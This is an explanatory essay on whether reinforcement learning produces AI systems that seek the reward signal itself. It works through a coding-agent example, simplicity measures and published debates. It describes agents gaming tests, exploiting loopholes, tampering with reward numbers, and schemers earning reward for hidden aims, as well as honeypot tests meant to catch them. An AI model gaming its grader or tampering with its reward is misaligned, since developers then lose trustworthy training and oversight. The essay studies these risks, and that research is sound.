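# Is maximizing the training signal the simplest goal that fits reinforcement-learning data?

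## What the training signal is, and what "simplest goal" means

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is interchangeably called the "training signal" or the "reward". AI companies use reinforcement learning to turn language models, which start out as predictors of text, into assistants and into agents that write software.

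AI safety researchers disagree about what a system trained by reinforcement learning ends up pursuing. Some expect it to pursue the reward itself. They reason that the goal "get a high reward" fits every attempt that training scored, and that training seems to favor simple solutions over complicated ones that fit equally well. Others answer that reward is hard to represent as a goal, that the system never perceives it, or that some ordinary feature of the task is a simpler goal. Much of the dispute depends on the words "reward", "goal" and "simple", each of which has more than one meaning.

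### How the training works

A policy is a rule that takes a situation and returns a probability for each possible action. In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the network computes the probabilities, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses "model" and "policy" interchangeably.

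An episode is a set of actions that share one reward. Often that means one coding session from start to finish, but *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from the AI-safety research group Redwood Research, explains that an episode doesn't always match a transcript. For example, if a model finishes a program and then earns a separate reward for reporting the mistakes in it, the reporting is a new episode in the same transcript. An episode can also span many transcripts if the work in them feeds into a single reward.

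After a batch of episodes, the training procedure changes the network's parameters, its millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Policy gradient methods, a common family, make the tokens of a well-rewarded episode more probable in similar contexts and the tokens of a poorly rewarded one less probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a usual refinement, which is to make the updates less noisy by comparing each reward with a baseline, roughly the expected reward.

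### A coding agent and four goals that fit its training

A coding agent is a language model that reads a request, edits files and runs commands. In this example, the agent receives a programming problem with ten tests in each training episode. Each test is a small program that checks whether the code gives the right output for some input. The agent's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from 0 to 10 from a reward model, a second network that developers trained to predict how a human reviewer would rate the work. Code that passes nine tests and scores 7 from the reward model gets a reward of 16. The tests and the reward model together are the grader.

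Real training looks much like this. Tests are the standard way to verify programs in reinforcement learning for code. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) contrasts the conventional reward, given only when a program passes every test, with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. Other systems combine tests with a learned judge. *CodeMidas* (2026), which relies on tests alone, lists CodeRL and R2E-Gym as examples. It also lists studies that found that tests miss errors. EvalPlus expanded existing test suites and caught faulty programs that the original suites had missed, and PatchDiff documented incorrect fixes that passed the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of software repairs.

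Still, in most episodes, code that does what the user asked also passes the tests, gets a good rating and earns a high reward number. So at least four goals would produce much the same behavior during training. The agent might aim to write good code, to pass the tests, to get high marks from the grader (the tests and the reward model together), or to maximize the reward number that the update uses. Three unusual situations are enough to tell all four apart.

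| Situation | Write good code | Pass the tests | Please the grader | Maximize the reward number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test demands a wrong answer, and the reward model does not notice | Gives the right answer | Gives the wrong answer | Gives the wrong answer | Gives the wrong answer |
| A hardcoded answer gains one test and costs three points from the reward model | Leaves it out | Puts it in | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
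| A bug lets the agent overwrite the number after grading, before the update uses it | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Overwrites it |

In the last row, the tests have run and the reward model has given its score by the time the agent can reach the number. Overwriting the number changes neither result, so an agent that cares about the grader's assessment gains nothing from it. It does benefit an agent that cares about the number used in the update, and Redwood Research expects such an agent to take the chance even if its code fails the tests and the logged reward stays low. The essay also describes a way to stage this situation, called the "honest test". Developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training process inside an isolated container and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The difficulty is that the AI may not believe the offer.

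Ordinary training data contains few cases where different goals lead to different behavior, and without such cases nobody can infer the goal from the behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) makes this point about models that follow their developers' intentions and models that follow the grader. The two produce identical outputs as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, and differ only once the model believes that the grader rewards something the developers do not want.

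### Reward-seeking, specification gaming and reward tampering

A reward-seeker is a system that chooses actions because it expects them to earn reward, and that would rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without the reward. The second condition comes from Alex Turner, a researcher who doubts that reinforcement learning generally produces such systems. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of an agent that would rather receive reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without receiving reward. Similarly, the coding agent, if it were a reward-seeker, would choose a broken program that earns the maximum reward over a working program that earns zero.

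Turner's definition depends only on an agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally or searching for ways to get more. Højmark and colleagues call a policy reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. For example, an agent might habitually edit test files whenever it has permission, regardless of what it believes about its grader. If such habits were broad enough to settle every choice of this kind in favor of reward, the agent would meet Turner's definition but not the stricter one, because it would keep editing test files after learning that graders had stopped rewarding it.

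In other respects, Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly. They include seeking approval from evaluators and from monitors that watch a model in use, so an agent that aims to please its grader qualifies whether or not it would tamper with the reward number. They treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree and context, since a model might think hard about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training and hardly at all in casual chat. Their definition also includes schemers, which earn reward in training as a means to some goal beyond the episode. While being graded, a schemer and a system that values reward for its own sake both do what they believe the grader rewards.

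Specification gaming and reward tampering are terms for behavior, whatever the motive. Specification gaming means earning reward by an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the answers to the tests. Reward tampering means changing the mechanism that computes or stores the reward, as in the last row of the table. A reward-seeker might do either, but so might other systems. One agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. Højmark and colleagues don't count this as reward-seeking because the agent had no awareness of its situation, though they concede that such awareness comes in degrees and that the boundary is blurry. Tampering can have other motives too. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI might seize control of its reward button to stop anyone from changing its values, which would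 show that it sought power, not that it wanted reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker whose grader never errs might do exactly what its developers hoped throughout training.

People use "reward hacking" to describe both hardcoding answers and pursuing reward, which obscures the difference between them. In a later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner blames the word "reward" for the confusion. Turner argues that if everyone had said "models sure are specification gaming a lot", few would have taken the observation as evidence about whether models want reward.

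### What "simple" can mean

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, finds most talk of simplicity in this debate too vague to assess. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) separates several meanings of the word, and the case for reward-seeking looks different under each.

One measure of simplicity is description length, meaning how long an ordinary computer program would have to be to do what the network does. The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. This length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for reward, "maximize reward" takes two words, while in a language that can refer only to individual characters on a screen, it might take pages. Theorists often set this problem aside because translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed length, that of the translator.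 Carlsmith is unsure when that fixed length can be ignored. The doubt has some merit for goals, because a constant can easily reverse the ranking of two goals whose descriptions differ in length by a few symbols.

The minimum description length principle turns this idea into a rule for choosing between models. As Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, present it, a model with parameters θ has a total cost of

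L(θ) − log Q_θ(y | x),

where L(θ) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model, and the second term is the number of bits it takes to describe the correct outputs y for the inputs x with the model's help. The best model has the lowest total, so a longer model must repay its length with better predictions. Now suppose that two goals account for every training episode equally well. Their second terms are equal and the shorter description wins. That is the intuition behind asking for the simplest goal that fits the data. Whether it carries over to networks with enough capacity to memorize their training data is, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, still in dispute.

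Carlsmith often prefers to count parameters instead, so that a goal is simple if the network needs few of them to encode it. This avoids having to choose a language, and there is a reason training would favor goals that are simple in this sense. Parameters that one algorithm leaves free can be used for other things, which may raise the reward. Carlsmith leaves open exactly how to count the parameters.

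A third measure is the share of parameter space that produces a behavior. Setting all of a network's parameters at random would produce some behaviors far more often than others, because many more settings lead to them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied this in small networks that compute Boolean functions, rules that assign a 0 or a 1 to every string of seven binary digits. There are 128 such strings, so there are 2^128 possible rules. The team drew 100 million random settings and recorded which rule each one produced. The probability P(f) of getting a rule f fell steeply as its complexity K(f) increased, consistent with an earlier result, P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where a and b are constants.

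This bias affected learning. Once a network has seen the correct answers for 64 of the strings, about 2 × 10^19 rules still fit perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the other 64. Trained networks did far better when the target rule was simple. When the team weakened the bias by drawing the starting parameters from a wider distribution, performance on those simple targets dropped. This is good evidence of a simplicity prior, meaning that training tends to favor simple solutions among those that fit equally well. But the networks were learning from correct answers on a toy problem, so we can only apply the result to the goals of a reinforcement-learning agent by analogy.

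For an actual language model, the shares are extremely small. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated a chance of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 that random starting parameters for Pythia 31M, a very small model, would land in the region around the trained network where behavior barely changes. The negative logarithm of that chance can be treated as a description length, about 1.2 billion bits, so the two measures are closely related. Networks that had overfitted, fitting their training examples but failing on new ones, occupied smaller regions, as expected for more complex solutions. Scherlis and Belrose think real training is unlikely to reach solutions in strict proportion to prior share and fit, but they defend weaker versions of the idea.

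The remaining usage, which Carlsmith warns against, is to call a hypothesis simple merely because it was probable to begin with. If a thousand townspeople are equally suspect, "the murderer is a man" is more likely than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and takes less evidence to establish. One can call the first hypothesis simpler, but only in a trivial sense. Occam's razor is the claim that hypotheses that are simple by some independent standard tend to be more probable, which could be false. If "simple" just means "probable", then the conclusion of "reward-seeking is simple, so training will probably produce it" only restates the premise.

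Share of parameter space comes close to this circularity, since it is itself a probability. Carlsmith raises this worry about the Levin bound, a theorem that links a function's probability to its complexity but may, on one reading, hold for any distribution. Mingard and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring complexity separately. They write out a rule's 128 outputs as a string and measure how well the string compresses, using a method related to the one behind zip files. Carlsmith considers earlier findings of this type more substantive than the theorem.

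### The goal and the network that pursues it

Any of these measures can apply to a goal alone or to the whole network that pursues it. Carlsmith describes an analysis by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, that adds up the complexity of the network's model of the world, its procedure for choosing actions, and its goal. The analysis assumes that the first two are the same for every candidate, so the simplest network is the one with the simplest content in its "goal slot". Carlsmith questions this assumption because a schemer has to work out why reward serves its further plans and when to stop seeking it, and that reasoning may take extra parameters.

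The coding agent has the same problem. "Maximize the reward number" is a short phrase, but a network that acts on it must also work out what this particular grader will check and turn that guess into code. "Pass the tests" is about as short, and an agent that can open the test file has much less to guess. A patchwork of motives, many narrow drives that each switch on in some contexts and together earn high reward, has no short description, yet each drive might take little to encode on its own. Comparing phrases can therefore rank the candidates differently from comparing networks. The ranking of networks also depends heavily on what the network already knows, because a goal adds less complexity if it reuses a concept the network needs anyway to understand the world.

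In this debate, a network has a "goal" if its choices depend on what it expects to bring about a certain result. An agent with the goal of passing tests, for example, would write different code if it came to expect different tests. The network need not be conscious, plan for the long term or have a single aim across all contexts. It also need not store the goal in a separate component; Hubinger's slot is a simplification, and Carlsmith suspects that real networks may be messier. Under a definition this loose, any behavior fits some goal, even if only the goal of producing exactly these tokens in exactly this context. A goal helps explain behavior when it is shorter than the list of behaviors it covers and when we can use it to predict what the agent will do if a test turns out to be wrong.

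## The argument that a perfect fit and a single goal favor reward-seeking

The main argument for expecting reward-seekers combines a claim about fit with a claim about length. Written out as premises, it runs:

1. A system that pursues reward never gives up reward in training for the sake of something else.
2. A system that pursues an imperfect proxy goal sometimes does. (A proxy goal is a goal about the task or environment that went along with reward in training, such as passing the tests.)
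3. One goal for all contexts has a shorter description than many goals for different contexts.
4. Among the solutions that fit, training favors short ones.

Therefore, training tends to produce reward-seekers.

An imperfect proxy loses reward somewhere by definition, so the dispute is over whether every proxy is imperfect. If some proxy matches reward in every training episode, it fits the data as well as reward does, and a preference for short solutions might favor the proxy.

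### Why any other goal should lose reward

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, argued for the claim about fit in the top-rated comment on Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that once a system understands the world well, a policy like "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to outperform a policy like "try to complete the task". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, should therefore favor the first policy. Christiano describes this as a tendency and grants that learned policies probably don't purely optimize anything.

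Suppose, for example, that one of the coding agent's ten tests requires a wrong answer and the reward model doesn't detect the error. An agent that aims to write good code might get a reward of 16, while one that works out what the faulty test requires gets 17. The update then makes the 17-point attempt more likely, along with the reasoning that led to it. If this happens often enough, an agent that started with the goal of writing good code will end up with a goal closer to maximizing the score.

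The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) makes the same case in *AI Goals Forecast*, an essay accompanying *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The essay asks what goals a fictional AI called Agent-3 would have. Agent-3 does the work of human research engineers and knows a great deal about its own situation. Kokotajlo argues that if it tried to do anything other than get reinforced, it would sometimes score lower in training than if it were obsessed with reinforcement, and training would then push it toward that obsession. His hypothesis covers both an AI that wants a high score and one that does whatever training would have reinforced, even after training has ended and even when it could edit the scoring code instead.

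Kokotajlo and two co-authors of the scenario, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each gave a rough probability that reinforcement would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's goals. Kokotajlo said 50%, Larsen 5% and Lifland 20%. Several goals can feature prominently at once, so Kokotajlo's 50% includes cases where the AI cares about reinforcement and much else. All three put at least 80% on mixtures in which different goals govern different contexts. For proxies, including generally useful goals such as acquiring resources, Kokotajlo said 50%, Larsen 80% and Lifland 50%. None of the three thought reinforcement more likely than proxies to feature prominently, and their highest and lowest estimates for reinforcement differed by a factor of ten even though they had considered the same arguments.

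The goal of getting reward fits every episode perfectly, but a system that has this goal can still be bad at achieving it, so even the premise that reward-seeking never loses reward needs some conditions. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay that models training mathematically, calls reward-seeking "always behaviorally fit", but assumes in a footnote that the model is intelligent enough, that it can infer what earns reward, and that training doesn't penalize long reasoning. A coding agent that misjudges what the reward model scores highly can get less reward than one that just writes good code. If the developers subtract reward for length, an agent also loses reward for every token it uses to reason about how the grader works.

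### Reward and what it was meant to indicate

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, argues that an agent's experience can't teach it to prefer what its developers want over the signal that measures it. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, he imagines a magic box that displays a number between zero and one for how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the number from the image, and an agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has at least two possible explanations for its rewards. They could equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both explanations fit every reward the agent has received.

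More experience of the same kind doesn't help the agent learn whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. An experiment would, and a capable agent could easily think of one, such as holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The agent would then receive the number on the paper as its reward, which refutes the explanation its developers hoped for, that the reward is the number on the box. Whenever the two numbers differ, the reward matches what the camera sees, so any evidence that distinguishes the two explanations will favor the camera.

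The developers might try to teach the difference by covering the camera themselves and pressing a button to mark those rewards as void. Cohen answers that the camera explanation still fits the data with a small amendment, namely that the reward is what the camera records unless someone has pressed the button. But the amendment makes the explanation longer, and Cohen would like to see research on whether developers could make it so complex that an agent never considers it.

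So simplicity can also favor the intended goal, and Cohen thinks it does in chess. One hypothesis that explains a chess program's rewards is that it gets reward for winning. Another is that a computer on Earth simulates the game, and that the program could get reward without winning by interfering with that computer. The second hypothesis is so much more complex that a rational agent wouldn't bother to test it. However, an agent that does varied work in the real world needs to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the hypothesis about the physical signal adds little complexity. If Cohen is right, the simplicity prior favors the intended goal much less in general systems than in narrow ones.

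Cohen's argument starts with an agent that forms hypotheses about the source of its reward and plans to get more of it. When the interviewers raised Turner's doubts about this starting point, Cohen said the disagreement is partly verbal, because "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent. Cohen's more substantial reply is about an agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another. The agent can't know in advance what each game requires, so it has to treat some observation, such as the on-screen score, as evidence about what to aim for, and it can interfere with that observation. This reply applies only to agents that see something like a score while they act.

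### An illustration of what exceptions cost

An example with invented numbers illustrates the claim about length. Suppose the coding agent goes through 10,000 training episodes, and pursuing the proxy "write good code" earns the highest available reward in 99% of them. In the other 100 episodes, something else would earn more. To earn as much as a perfect reward-seeker, a network with this proxy needs extra information about when to depart from it.

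If the 100 episodes have nothing in common, the network needs something like a list. An efficient code spends log₂(1/p) bits on an event with probability p. That comes to about 6.64 bits for each failure and 0.0145 bits for each of the 9,900 ordinary episodes:

100 × 6.64 + 9,900 × 0.0145 ≈ 808 bits.

These bits only mark which episodes are exceptions. Describing what to do in each one would take more.

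Now suppose that all 100 failures come from the same bug in one testing tool. A single rule then covers them all, which is to give the answer the tool marks as correct whenever the tool appears. Picking one condition out of a billion candidates takes about 30 bits, because 2^30 is roughly a billion. If the proxy never fails, the network needs no bits for exceptions.

Reward-seeking is the shorter solution only if its extra length, compared with the bare proxy, is less than the length the exceptions add. Nobody has measured that extra length, but Carlsmith offers a rough ceiling on part of it. If a network's model of the world contains 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, a 50-bit label is enough to identify any one of them. Turning one known concept into a goal, instead of the easiest concept available, should therefore take at most about 50 extra bits, or 50 parameters at one bit each.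 Carlsmith made this estimate to compare schemers with other systems and warns that the details are tricky.

| How the proxy fails | Cost of the exceptions | Shorter solution if reward-seeking costs 50 extra bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated failures | 808 bits | Reward-seeking |
| 100 failures that two rules cover | 60 bits | Reward-seeking |
| 100 failures that one rule covers | 30 bits | The proxy with its rule |
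| No failures | 0 bits | The proxy |

The variety of failures therefore matters more than their number. A hundred instances of one bug favor the proxy, but two unrelated kinds of failure are enough to favor reward-seeking. If reward-seeking took 500 extra bits to specify, it would be favored only if the proxy needed 17 separate rules to account for its failures.

Even when the failures are unrelated, a reward-seeker may have no advantage. It has no list of them either, so it must work out from the situation that good code won't get the best score in this episode. If nothing in the situation shows this, it fails too. It saves the 808 bits only when the failures look patternless to someone thinking about the task but make sense to someone thinking about the grader. For example, an agent that asks what the person who wrote the tests got wrong might catch a dozen unrelated errors with one line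 of reasoning. But this reasoning takes up parameters of its own, which Carlsmith's 50 bits don't include.

The illustration also assumes that the proxy must match the reward-seeker everywhere, which training doesn't require. An agent that writes good code and occasionally loses reward needs no exceptions. If it loses one point per failure, it loses an average of 0.01 points per episode, out of a reward of around 16. Whether training will add 30 or 50 bits of machinery to recover that hundredth of a point depends on the learning rate, the noise in the rewards and the length of training. Description length alone can't answer this, because it doesn't determine how much extra reward is needed to justify each added bit.

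Some authors think a single goal has an advantage over many that has nothing to do with bits. Redwood Research suggests that training might favor widely applicable patterns of thought because it reinforces them in more circumstances, though other broad goals, such as being deployed, would benefit too. *Physics of RL* simulates this effect. In its model, each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and both kinds of attempt can eventually earn full reward. If reasoning about reward starts with an advantage in skill and carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skill does, then with more varied training tasks it can take over from a smaller starting share. The result depends mostly on those two conditions, and the essay calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic. Turner accepts that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward on every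 task while reinforcing each task-specific habit only in its own context, but adds that the same curriculum selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities.

### Selection favors whatever goes along with reward

Turner makes this point about selection more generally. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal location, and the goal is the only red object. Selecting agents for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Training can't favor an agent that wants reward over one that wants red objects, because they always score the same. Turner expects most rewards to coincide with many other outcomes in this way.

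The example shows that a good fit alone can't single out reward, but it stipulates that the task and the reward match perfectly. Christiano replies that an agent won't plausibly learn to pursue the task instead of the reward unless the two match perfectly in practice, which he calls "an extremely strong condition". Real graders make mistakes because tests contain errors and reward models have odd biases, so there will be episodes where an agent that pursues only the task earns less reward.

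Turner and Christiano are describing different training data. In Turner's example, reward matches the task perfectly, so both goals fit equally well and the choice between them depends on the simplicity prior. Christiano expects an imperfect match, which would make reward-seeking fit better, by an amount that depends on how often task and reward diverge. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on the essay, points out that an agent might never encounter a divergence in training if the only way to get undeserved reward were to seize control of the whole reward system. But a model that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by considering what the rater will like, so task and reward diverge in nearly every episode rather than in 1% of them.

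Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, replied to Finnveden that training is sure to favor the policy with the higher reward only if other things are equal, and they may not be. For instance, regularization, which penalizes complicated or extreme parameter settings, could favor a policy that consistently earns slightly less reward than another.

Whether a proxy matches reward also depends on what the agent can do. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of a person who wants an AI to put an apricot on a plate and presses a reward button on seeing one there. While the AI can do little except fetch apricots, the person presses the button exactly when an apricot is on the plate. Once the AI can make a convincing fake or reach the button, it can get reward without providing an apricot. Arbital expects that an AI trained with current methods would first learn to produce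 apricots, then switch to easier ways of getting reward as they became available. This is a thought experiment, but it suggests that a proxy that fits perfectly early in training may stop fitting later.

Experimental evidence also suggests that models take such opportunities. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained language models with reinforcement learning in four games with built-in loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit them without being told to. This supports the premise that an agent devoted to the intended task would have lost reward. However, it doesn't show whether the models came to want reward or picked up a habit of using each loophole.

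In the coding example, Christiano's rejoinder gives a good reason to expect training to weaken the goal of writing good code, because faulty tests and a fallible reward model lower the reward for pursuing it. It gives a weaker reason to expect the agent to want the reward number itself. An agent that aims to get high marks from the tests and the reward model earns full reward in every episode except those in which it could tamper with the number after grading. If developers keep the number out of reach, there are no such episodes, and pleasing the grader is a perfect proxy of the sort Turner describes. Imperfect grading can therefore shift an agent's goal from doing the task to pleasing the grader without making it want the reward number.

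An agent might also avoid experiences in which reward and task completion diverge. Byrnes points out that the two may be closely correlated in the first episodes, and that the agent might come to want either or both. If it comes to want task completion and by then understands its situation, it can foresee that certain experiences would change what it wants. It may avoid them, much as people who have never tried heroin avoid it, and training can't reinforce actions the agent never takes.

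Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, finds this combination of abilities strange. An agent that can predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward, and Cannell expects any sensible planner to seek it. Turner answers that people knew vices reinforce themselves long before they knew that brains have reward circuitry. This disagreement matters more for agents that choose their own experiences than for language models, whose developers choose the tasks. For example, a coding agent can't skip an episode because it has a faulty test, though it can choose not to exploit the test.

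### Evolution as a counterexample

Turner also objects that the argument from selection would lead to a false conclusion about humans. Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success at passing on their genes, including through relatives. If selecting for something always produced creatures that pursue it, humans would care above all about genetic fitness, and they don't. So even if training selects for reward, that doesn't by itself show that training produces reward-seekers.

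One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that selection always produces agents that pursue what it selects for. But Christiano and Kokotajlo only need the claim that it often does, and the evidence from humans on that is harder to interpret. It comes from two analogies. One compares AI training with evolution, and reward with genetic fitness. The other compares training with learning during a person's life, and reward with the brain's own reinforcement signals, such as dopamine. Kokotajlo lists the second among the reasons to doubt the hypothesis, since most people are not obsessed with their own reinforcement. The closest examples are drug addicts and people who put their own happiness above everything else. On evolution, Kokotajlo notes that wanting children and grandchildren might count as fairly close to wanting genetic fitness, but that most people also care about reputation,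 honesty, careers and much else.

Christiano regards the comparison with humans as weak evidence, because much more goes on in a brain than a search for behavior that gets a high reward. The desire for one's children to succeed and the fear of death, for example, don't seem to Christiano to come from reinforcement learning alone. Byrnes partly disagrees and thinks reward during a person's life has an outsized influence on what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes would soften Turner's thesis from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "the agent won't necessarily try".

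Cohen replies that evolution is a slow and crude optimizer that hasn't finished, and expects people to move toward explicitly maximizing their fitness over many more generations. Evolution also tests a trait only in situations that occur. Sperm banks offer a man a very easy way to have many descendants, but they are too recent for evolution to have produced men who are eager to use them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could generate imaginary situations of this kind, find the ones where the old proxy fails, and correct the agent before it meets them in reality.

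This difference is real, but its size depends on how developers train the network. Cohen is thinking of algorithms that practice on imagined situations. Turner limits the essay's argument to policy gradient methods, which adjust the network only after attempts it has made. With those methods, developers would have to build the unusual situations themselves as training tasks. If they build few, training resembles evolution before sperm banks, and the network keeps its old proxies.

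Another weakness of the evolution analogy favors reward-seeking. For nearly all of human evolution, nobody had the concept of genetic fitness, so no mutation could have made anyone pursue it directly. A language model, however, is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Evolution therefore shows that strong selection can leave proxies in place when organisms have no concept of what is being selected for, but it is weaker evidence about a system that already has the concept of reward.

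### What a limited amount of training leaves undecided

The premise that imperfect proxies lose reward implies that training selects against them, but not that training runs long enough to eliminate them. One counterargument Kokotajlo gives is that the situations in which a proxy loses reward may be too rare to make a difference in a finite number of steps. For example, if a proxy fails on average once in 100,000 episodes, a run of 10,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no failure. Even if the proxy fails in 1% of episodes, the agent has to try the better action before training can reinforce it. The same run would then contain about 100 opportunities to try that action, and an agent that tries it once in every thousand opportunities would have only about a 10% chance of trying it during the run.

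Textbook theorems guarantee that some reinforcement-learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner explains that these theorems don't apply here because they require the algorithm to cover every situation, and a real agent that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself. Value iteration, one of these algorithms, keeps a table estimating how much reward can follow from each situation, and repeatedly passes these estimates back to the situations that lead there. If a drug on the other side of the world carried an enormous reward, and the algorithm covered every situation, the drug's value would spread back through the table until the agent set off to get it.

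Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also commented on Turner's essay, concludes that agents may learn goals other than reward well before training converges, and asks why we should focus on the best possible policies. Cohen expects better algorithms to shrink this gap by discarding less rewarding policies faster than evolution does. That seems likely, but an agent could still get the maximum reward in training without thinking about reward. *Physics of RL* notes that even unlimited training could in principle produce a lookup table, a memorized list of good actions for every training environment. The table's enormous length counts against it, so here the argument depends on the simplicity prior and not on fit.

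Developers can also select for more than high reward. Kokotajlo notes that an alignment team could set up honeypots, which are test situations that offer a large reward for something the developers' written rules plainly forbid. A pure reward-seeker should break the rules to get the reward, and developers could then discard or retrain it. Redwood Research warns that training directly on the results of such tests may only teach an AI to disbelieve the offers.

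Kokotajlo's last counterargument concerns behavior after training, when Agent-3 would meet situations unlike any in its training and carry out plans more complicated than any it had practiced. No reward would have shaped its behavior in those situations, so that behavior would depend on which of the goals that fit the training data it had learned. Kokotajlo allows that this goal may be a proxy that predicts reward throughout training and is simpler for the network than reward itself.

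## How hard it is to represent the signal as a goal

Carlsmith puts an upper limit of about 50 bits on turning a concept the network already has into a goal. This limit applies to reward only if the network has a concept of reward and that concept is definite enough to serve as a goal.

### The quantities that "reward" can refer to

Suppose again that the coding agent's code passes nine tests and gets a 7 from the reward model. Those two results are the grader's evaluation. Software adds them to get a computed score of 16, writes a copy to a log file for the developers, and sends the score to the training algorithm.

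The algorithm often doesn't use the 16 as it stands. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, train their models with a common method called GRPO, which has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the rewards within the group. Each attempt gets an "advantage",

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the other three attempts in a group of four score 12, a reward of 16 becomes an advantage of +1.73, and training makes that attempt more likely. If the other three score 17, the same 16 becomes −1.73, and training makes the attempt less likely. An agent that wanted the number in the update to be as high as possible would therefore want its other attempts at the problem to fail.

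The remaining candidate is the return, which is the credit that a single action gets. Redwood Research gives the standard formula,

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …,

where r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 now yields a higher return than a reward of 6 two steps later, which counts as only 4.86. An agent that wants the highest total for the episode would wait for the 6. One that cares only about the return on its current action would take the 5.

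| Quantity | In the example | What would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's opinion | Nine tests passed and a rating of 7 | Corrupting the code that adds up the results |
| Computed score | 16 | Changing the score after the addition, or the copies made from it |
| Number in the log file | 16 | Editing the log after the software has written it |
| Number used in the update | +1.73 or −1.73, depending on the other attempts | Overwriting the value that the update reads, or changing the other attempts' scores |
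| Return on one action | 16, if the whole reward comes at the end and γ = 1 | Giving several rewards within an episode and discounting the later ones |

Training data rarely contain such cases, because the software computes each quantity from the one before and the agent usually can't reach any of them. When developers give a single reward at the end of an episode, which Redwood Research describes as standard for language models, seeking return on the action and seeking reward on the episode lead to the same behavior. Small differences can still arise by accident. For example, some algorithms limit how far each action's probability can move in one update, which can give actions in the same episode slightly different incentives.

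This ambiguity adds very little to the length of the goal. If a network has a concept for each of the five quantities, specifying one takes log₂5, or about 2.3 bits. The network may not need to specify one. Redwood Research extends much of its analysis of reward-seekers to systems with a rough sense of "scoring well on the task", and a concept that vague might be simpler to represent than any of the precise ones. But a vague goal makes it hard to predict what the agent will do when the quantities differ.

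Richard Ngo gives several examples of how much this could matter, though he doesn't think any of them is particularly likely. An agent that wants the highest possible share of the available reward might shorten its training to one step, get a perfect score, and stop. An agent that wants a high score from its critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, might rewrite the critic to score everything highly. The examples support the more general point that getting reward by doing tasks is quite different from getting it by taking over the training setup, and an agent that learned to do the first won't automatically do the second.

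Paul Christiano answers that in all these cases the agent still seizes control of something and does something bad, even if it doesn't care about holding on to power. Which version of reward the agent wants may matter little to someone worried about AI takeover, but it matters more for the argument from simplicity, which works only if some version of reward is a simpler goal than the ordinary alternatives.

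### Whether reward is a natural concept

Ngo expects reward to be a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and far removed from the text or video that a system observes while it acts. Reward also has no obvious meaning outside training, and even within training it depends on the algorithm, as the step from 16 to −1.73 illustrates. Ngo compares reward to genes. People find it easier to care about their children, whom they can see, than about their genes.

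Christiano doesn't accept the comparison, because a capable model, unlike our ancestors, will know the relevant concept. He suggests comparing "have children during my life" with "have a legacy after I'm gone". People want both, even though nobody observes their own legacy. He adds that some training methods explicitly teach a network to predict reward, and that it would be odd to call reward a remote concept for such a network. Ngo was criticizing an account of reward-maximizing AI by Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, who also finds the concept easy to grasp. She can readily imagine an AI asking how much reward an episode would get if developers sampled it for training. She thinks it about 50% likely that such a system would care about some version of reward.

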